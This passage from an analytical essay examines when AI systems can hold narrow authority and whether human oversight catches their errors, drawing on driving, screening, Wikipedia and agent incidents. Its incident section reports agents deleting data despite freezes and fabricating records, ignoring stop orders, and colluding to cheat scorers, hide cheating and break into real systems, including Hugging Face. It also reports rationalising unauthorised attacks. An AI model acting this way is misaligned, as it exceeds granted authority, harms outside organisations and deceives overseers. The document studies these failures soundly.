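The recalls do provide some evidence that human supervision of the cars works. Waymo and its regulators could bar the cars from one kind of road and leave them in control everywhere else. Waymo took the same approach to flooded roads, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from the riskiest places while it worked on a permanent fix (recall report filed with NHTSA, 2026). An employer could similarly withdraw an AI manager's power to dismiss people and still let it order stock.

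### Eye screening and mammograms

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff photographed each patient's eyes, and the software recommended either a visit to a specialist or another screening in a year. It detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

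The consequences of those error rates are limited, though the rates may sound high for a system working alone. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 87 of them and needlessly refers about 80 of the other 900. A specialist corrects the needless referrals at the next appointment. The 13 patients it misses should come back in a year, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next screening to help. The same error rates would be much more dangerous in screening for a disease that kills within a month.

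The MASAI trial gave software a smaller role and tested it on far more people, about 100,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the software decided only whether a second would read it too.

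According to the summary in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If workload is proportional to the number of readings, a little over one mammogram in ten still had two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 participants.

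Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because they include cancers that readers missed. These were 12% less common with AI support. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had designed this part of the trial to show that AI support was no worse than two readers, and it met that standard.

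The software sorts some cancers wrongly. A retrospective study of what appears to be the same version found that it scored 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening at 10, so about one in eight would have had only one reader. It also scored 45% of the interval cancers at 10, and the radiologists had not caught those. The software and the radiologists apparently miss different cancers. That may be why they work well together, unlike Claudius and its AI chief executive, which overlooked the same things.

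### Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot

Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has removed vandalism from Wikipedia without human approval. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study of the bot's introduction, when it caught about 70% of vandalism. Editors spent weeks publicly debating whether a program should be able to overrule them. In response, the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created a formal way for editors, who couldn't alter the bot themselves, to appeal its decisions to people who could. Its error rate fell over time.

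The bot scores each edit for how likely it is to be vandalism and reverses those that score above a threshold, which is the most important limit on the bot. Its developers set the threshold by deciding what share of good edits they will let it wrongly reverse. According to their documentation, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism when that share is 0.25%, and about 40% when it is 0.1%.

In a batch of 10,000 edits that includes 500 acts of vandalism, the looser setting removes 275 acts of vandalism and about 24 good edits. The stricter setting removes 200 and about 10, so it leaves people 75 more acts of vandalism to clean up but spares about 14 good edits. Wikipedia's editors should decide how to weigh a volunteer's wasted work against an insult that stays up for ten minutes, just as the payoffs in the timecard case were for the employer to decide.

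The bot's mistakes are also easy to undo. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so anyone can restore an edit in seconds. The bot generally won't reverse the same person's edits to a page more than once a day, so an editor who disagrees can put the text back.

### Conditions for narrow authority

These systems have several things in common, and a manager's or commander's work has only some of them.

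| Condition | In these systems | A shop manager | A commander choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined domain | Mapped streets, one kind of image, edits to a page | Partly: orders and refunds, but also whatever else happens that day | Seldom: the enemy tries to create situations nobody planned for |
| Outcomes that people soon learn | Seconds for a crash, up to about two years for an interval cancer | Yes for stock, no for the people she dismissed | Often never |
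| Many similar cases | Millions of miles, 100,000 women | Hundreds of orders, perhaps one dismissal a year | Few, and each war is different |
| A fallback to people | Remote staff, a specialist, any editor | The owner, usually within a day | Sometimes only seconds to respond |

These systems also have a fairly safe fallback when a case is unclear. The car can usually pull over, the eye software can refer the patient, and the bot can leave the edit alone. A shop manager can often wait until tomorrow, but a commander may have no safe option, since holding fire could lose the ship.

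Meeting the conditions doesn't make a system reliable. Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under much the same conditions as Waymo, until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 and California suspended its permits. What the conditions do is let people find out how reliable a system is before it has done too much harm, and withdraw its authority if necessary. (How many miles or decisions count as proof is a separate question.)

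Decisions within a single job also differ in how many of the conditions they meet. Ordering milk for a café meets all of them, because the manager does it every few days, she soon learns whether the milk ran out or went sour, and a barista can buy more. Hiring meets fewer, though a chain with 400 branches makes enough hires to measure how long people stay. Deciding whether to open the café the day after a staff member dies meets almost none.

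### Breaking a role into tasks

Someone who bases trust on reliability can reply that a manager's role is just a collection of such decisions. An employer could list them and hand over the ones where software does less harm, without ever deciding whether AI can manage a shop. The manager might first give up milk orders and small refunds, then the rota, and after some years keep only a handful of decisions.

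Driving gives this reply some support. It too consists of smaller tasks, such as merging, giving way and stopping for pedestrians, and Waymo's software switches between them many times a minute. Fifty years ago, it would have been reasonable to say that choosing the right task at each moment took human judgment. The crash record on surface streets suggests that software can now make that choice very well.

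The objection is that choosing among tasks is the judgment in question, and that dividing the role into tasks only hides that judgment. Each of Waymo's rules about buses was sound, but the cars chose wrongly between them. In the timecard case, the absences might call for applying the attendance policy, applying the rules on protected leave, or repairing the time clock. If the case goes to the attendance software, someone or something has already made the important decision wrongly.

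Sorting errors can also be hard to see. Suppose an employer has a separate program for each kind of case, and each program is right on 99% of cases of its own kind. If 3% of cases go to the wrong program, which then gets them wrong, the overall error rate is about 4%, and three-quarters of the errors come from sorting. Testing each program separately on its own kind of case would still show 99% accuracy.

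Sorting is a decision, and its errors can be measured. It was the only decision the software controlled in MASAI, and the software sorted an estimated one in eight cancers wrongly. This only partly answers the objection, because the software had just two options, a radiologist read the mammogram either way, and interval cancers later revealed many of the misses. A manager has no fixed list of options, and part of her job is to notice when a new one is needed. Even in driving, where engineers have spent years writing down what can happen, Waymo has kept finding situations in which its software puts the wrong consideration first.

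If an employer has a person sort the cases, that person has to look at every one, which is much of the work the software was meant to save. If software sorts them, the employer could test it by mixing in some cases that belong to none of the programs and counting how many it passes to a person.

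## Incidents in which agents misjudged their situation or authority

Since 2025, several agents connected to live systems have deleted data or broken into strangers' computers when they should have stopped or asked a person. Accounts of these incidents often record what people had told the agent and what it could do, and sometimes how it reasoned. They therefore help distinguish missing context from poor judgment, but they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong.

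### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show him all proposed changes first. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that 1,206 executives' records were lost and that the agent made up 4,000 user records to cover the damage.

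The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. The agent may therefore have lacked information about recovery. It seems less likely that it lacked his instructions, because Lemkin had written his main constraints in capital letters, but only a full log could rule out that they had dropped out of its context window.

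The agent's statement that it "panicked instead of thinking", quoted by Tom's Hardware, is weak evidence of what caused its actions. The statement resembles a junior programmer's apology, and a language model will write a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it matches the cause.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but Replit's software still let it alter the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating the database developers experiment on from the one customers use, and it added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures should make a similar lapse much less damaging, but they don't make the agent better at obeying an instruction not to change anything.

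### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, four sources told the Financial Times that two outages happened because engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that, in the newspaper's account, Kiro decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Huang reports that the December outage lasted 13 hours.

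Amazon blames user error. It says that a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) disrupted one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer inquired about it, and that the second outage never happened. The newspaper article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

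Both accounts could be true. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent would choose it as a repair, and Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did. The company also says that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts this but points out that a person didn't cause this one. An engineer who discovers that she can delete a live service will usually ask a colleague first, and if the newspaper is right, Kiro did not. The agent's part in the outage remains uncertain, because Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to protect its reputation, and the newspaper's sources are unnamed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

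According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of outages in the company's online shop. Amazon replied in a separate statement that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In the outage that involved the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool lacked local knowledge, since some employees presumably knew that the page was out of date. It could only advise, and its mistake took effect because the engineer trusted it.

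### The inbox that was too large

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In February 2026 it began deleting emails in bulk. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

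Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which Yue explains what happened. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent whose context window is full replaces older text with a shorter version. The agent lost her instruction when it shortened the text containing it. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks could not have revealed the fault.

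If Yue is right, the agent lacked context in the simplest sense. But compaction is unlikely to explain why it ignored her commands to stop, since those were recent. Perhaps it didn't read new messages until it had finished a batch. Her explanation also doesn't easily fit the agent's reply when she questioned it afterwards. It said that it remembered her rule and had broken it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. However, she had already told it that it had acted without her approval, so the reply is poor evidence of what its context window held during the deletions.

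Huang argues that the Replit, Amazon and OpenClaw cases share a structure. People authorise a task, the software checks each operation separately, and a series of operations that each look acceptable adds up to something nobody authorised. This is a real danger, but it doesn't describe these cases very well. Lemkin and Yue had each told their agents to do nothing without approval, so the first unapproved deletion broke the rule. The description fits the Amazon case better, but Huang relies on the Financial Times' account of it and leaves out Amazon's reply.

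### Laboratory agents on other people's systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

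Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the days of further intrusion did nothing for their scores. Knowing this might have stopped the attack, but the agents could have seen that it was out of bounds anyway. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of its goal. Another paused over the same problem until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead. It took this for authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part.

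OpenAI traces much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that increasingly elaborate cheating had earned rewards in one of the main model's training runs. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks and to stop or ask for clarification.

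The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

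Each model later came across signs that its target was real, so these incidents were an unplanned version of the missing-fact test from the timecard case.

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued the attack. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that releasing harmful software on the real internet would be wrong. It then argued itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. (Its training data presumably ended earlier.) The software ran on 15 real systems.
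- An internal research model concluded that the system it had broken into was real and unconnected with the exercise, and stopped without being told.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. Scientific American reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

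### Judgment, intentions or the set-up

Anthropic says its incidents were closer to a failure of the set-up than of alignment, which is how well a model's aims match its developer's. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

In nearly every case, changing the set-up but not the model would have prevented the harm. Lemkin's agent could have worked on a copy of the database, and Yue's could have had permission to read her emails but not delete them. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The company also had a system that monitors models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before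 the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several earlier signs.

Still, the fact that a better set-up would have prevented the damage doesn't show that the agent's judgment or aims were sound. The set-up can explain why an agent was able to do damage while its judgment or aims explain why it tried.

None of the investigators reports an agent with a hidden agenda. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they did try to alter records to hide their cheating from the scorer. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie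 grants a wish as worded and ignores what the person wanted.

But an agent can have bad aims without a secret plan. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, but many of the agents pursued a passing score even after noting in their reasoning that the method was unauthorised. That is at least partly a failure of intentions, which more context would not have fixed. Opus 4.7's conduct looks more like poor judgment, since its assigned task was to attack and it gave too little weight to the discovery that the target was real. Yue's case looks mostly like missing context. Mythos 5's case is the hardest to classify. Its conclusion about the simulation was an honest mistake if the evidence misled it, but something worse if it was rationalising what it was already going to do.

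A transcript alone may not be enough to answer such a question. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR and Redwood's inquiry was much narrower, and nearly all its data came from one week.

### Whether more capable models keep to their authority

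Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop when it identified its target as real. This is encouraging, and would make sense if more capable models are better at working out their situation. But the models did different exercises and encountered different evidence, and Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident. The newest model had also scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one before it stopped.

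The AI Security Institute's results point the other way. Mythos 5, a more recent model than Opus 4.7, accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. The evaluation covered seven models, so if each had an equal share of the runs, about half of Mythos 5's included an unsanctioned action. At OpenAI, the agents behind the attack used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and some pursued riskier strategies the longer they reasoned.

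Training may matter more than capability. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same tests, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. It is hard to tell how much of that difference is due to the models' conduct without knowing how many agents ran on each model.

A more obedient model can also do more harm if it is more skilled. Suppose an older agent exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and does damage in one in twenty of those cases, while a newer one exceeds it in 1% of tasks but does damage in half of them. The share of tasks that end in damage then rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Skill also affects which incidents become known, because a weak agent that tries to leave its test environment usually fails, and few people report failed attempts.

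### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports describe bad decisions and leave out the uneventful ones, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents make mistakes. Nobody has published how many database changes Replit's agents made correctly that July, or how many inboxes OpenClaw tidied without trouble. The stories about Luna's toilet seat covers and Mona's eggs have the same limitation.

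Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a model got into a real system. The AI Security Institute found ten in 122, or about one in 12, but it counted runs with unsanctioned attempts. None of those attempts succeeded, so the institute's total would be zero by Anthropic's measure. The institute's figure also comes from a single evaluation in which something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's covers a much larger set of runs, many of which may have offered no route to a real target.

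Incident databases can get basic facts wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the agent attempted to delete Yue's emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. *Incident 1542* is based on one press report, and an editor created the entry nearly four months after the event.

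Reporting also favours unusual cases. In a hypothetical example, agents and people each make 100 million changes to live databases. Agents make a destructive error once in 100,000 changes, and people once in 50,000. If journalists report one in ten of the agents' errors and one in 1,000 of the people's, readers will see 100 stories about agents and two about people, even though people made twice as many errors. Agents' errors can also be undercounted when nobody notices them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

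People also make errors of this general kind. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data from a live database, thinking he was working on its duplicate, and the company permanently lost about six hours of changes. A month later, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and disrupted much of the company's cloud storage for about four hours. But these were slips, and neither engineer had read and disregarded an instruction to leave the system alone. An employer may reasonably worry more about an agent that ignores a freeze on changes than about a person who types in the wrong window, even if both do the same damage.

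A large software company could make the comparison these reports lack. It already has records of which changes came from people, which came from agents, and which it had to reverse. It would need to compare changes of similar difficulty, since agents may get the easier ones. It would also need to count separately the changes that broke an explicit instruction.

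## Does human oversight catch errors?

Organisations often respond to AI mistakes by adding a person. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This works only if the senior colleague notices what the system and the engineer missed. The case for keeping people in charge also assumes that human oversight makes up for what AI lacks. Experiments on overseers give good reason to doubt this, at least when the overseer has to approve a long series of decisions.

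### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person either to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an experiment at Volvo Cars described in the Straits Times column, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Experts are prone to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. Amazon's preference for senior reviewers therefore makes sense, although seniority removed only part of the bias.

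Language models explain their answers fluently, which may make their errors harder to spot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over the arithmetic but still does the reasoning. They ran three experiments on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

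Some participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

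The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and those who consulted it may already have been less sure of the answer. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. Relying on the chatbot was not foolish. If people had behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average score. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. But an overseer is there to catch the system's errors, so a habit of deferring that is sensible for a user may make an overseer almost useless.

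In the third experiment, a small bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback helped some participants catch errors. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among the others. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. Few overseers get feedback this quickly. A manager who approves a wrongful dismissal may not learn of the mistake for months, if at all.

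The participants were solving puzzles for small sums, and professionals reviewing real decisions might take more care. How an organisation presents the AI's output also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so reviewers who choose their own software might pick the least effective design.

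### When a person improves the result

A person can be biased and still improve the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table shows the difference between the combination and the better of the two, in standard deviations so that experiments can be compared.

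| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| People alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

One of the studies used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so giving them the final say produced four more errors per 100 reviews than leaving the decision to the AI. Similar participants identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, so giving them the final say produced 17 fewer errors per 100 birds than leaving the decision to the AI.

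Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the evidence on bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. It also means that if the AI improves until it outperforms a reviewer, her corrections will on average start to reduce accuracy, even if her own skill hasn't changed. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so today's models would probably outperform people on more of the tasks.

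Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. Dividing the work between the person and the AI may be more promising. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each in advance, and their average result was positive, though it could be due to chance.

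These experiments may understate the value of reviewers whose main contribution is local knowledge. When a person and an AI look at the same photograph of a bird, the person can't check a personnel file or phone a colleague to learn more. The experiments mostly test whether people can combine their own judgment with a machine's, and the results are poor. These results are much weaker evidence about a reviewer who can find out that an employee is on protected leave.

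### Loss of skill

An overseer who seldom does the work herself may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen seem to help. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma was 8.1 percentage points higher with these tools. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed when the tool was off.

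Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

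The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the tool.

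In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other things. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

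They also point out that loss of skill could make AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before the tool arrives, and afterwards in 30% with the tool and 22% without it. A trial that compared examinations with and without the tool would report a gain of eight points, but the gain over the original rate would be only two. The same problem could affect any trial in which the same people work with and without AI.

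### How people supervise agents

Software developers now supervise AI agents every day, and the companies that sell the agents can count how often they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

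Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the numbers could have other explanations. People who disliked the agent probably gave it up long before their 750th session. Users who approve each action can also refuse one when asked, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained an error they should have stopped.

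Users' reasons for interrupting the agent support the view that people have context it lacks. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), though that figure is rough because Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it.

Human oversight seems to work much less well when people approve one action at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make tells ITPro that a reviewer who approves 99% of an AI's proposals is probably a rubber stamp. But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of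 commands.

Planting errors is a better test of oversight. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own data would probably do better, though it is hard to know by how much. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

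In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An AI agent that makes fewer errors may therefore make its overseer worse at spotting the ones it does make.

People do push back when they are asked about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections may reflect taste, but they suggest that people review a few important choices more carefully than hundreds of small ones. Luciana Rousseau of the recruitment company Morson Group recommends in ITPro that reviewers concentrate on unfamiliar cases, conflicting evidence and actions that are hard to reverse. An organisation then needs a way to identify those cases without having a person check everything.

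### When a rule requires a reviewer

If reviewers often miss errors, requiring human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which he thinks the evidence shows people mostly can't do. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can defend a bad one by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

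Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all for that decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Unaided officials have never had to meet such a demanding standard, and the parole and bail studies suggest that many would fail. Applying the standard only to algorithms could therefore protect an existing process that makes more mistakes. It is also harder to prove that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems than that reviewers miss errors, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule.

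In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for its failures despite having had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator's presence protects the technology and the company behind it.

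A crash in March 2018 fits her description fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it sounded a warning only about 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to cause. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had assigned her to monitor an automated system, a task that people are known to do badly.

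Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware tells ITPro that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an AI agent's role would then answer for how the process works, and an employee who reviews one exception would answer only for the decision she was really able to make.

### What oversight does besides catching errors

A defender of oversight can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a reviewer doesn't have to catch every error to be useful. Even an inattentive reviewer will probably notice a recurring fault. If she catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and each catch is independent, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20. Her chance is lower if whatever makes her miss one action also makes her miss the others. One catch may be enough if it leads someone to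 investigate the system, but it does little good if she only refuses that action and moves on.

Oversight may also prevent errors, because engineers and executives presumably take more care over a system when they expect someone to question its decisions. A person in the process can restrain the organisation as well as the software, since a manager told to sign 200 unlawful dismissals can refuse or go to a newspaper. The harm this prevents is hard to measure because people seldom record the schemes they abandon for fear of discovery.

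The right to appeal has a clearer advantage because it brings in the person who knows the missing fact. The employee on protected leave can tell a reviewer who has seen only her timecards why she was absent. Wikipedia's editors gained a similar way to challenge the anti-vandalism bot. But appeals uncover only errors that somebody has a reason to complain about. Nobody would have appealed against Claudius's discounts or Luna's tolerance of lateness. People also have to know that a system made the decision and have the time to contest it.

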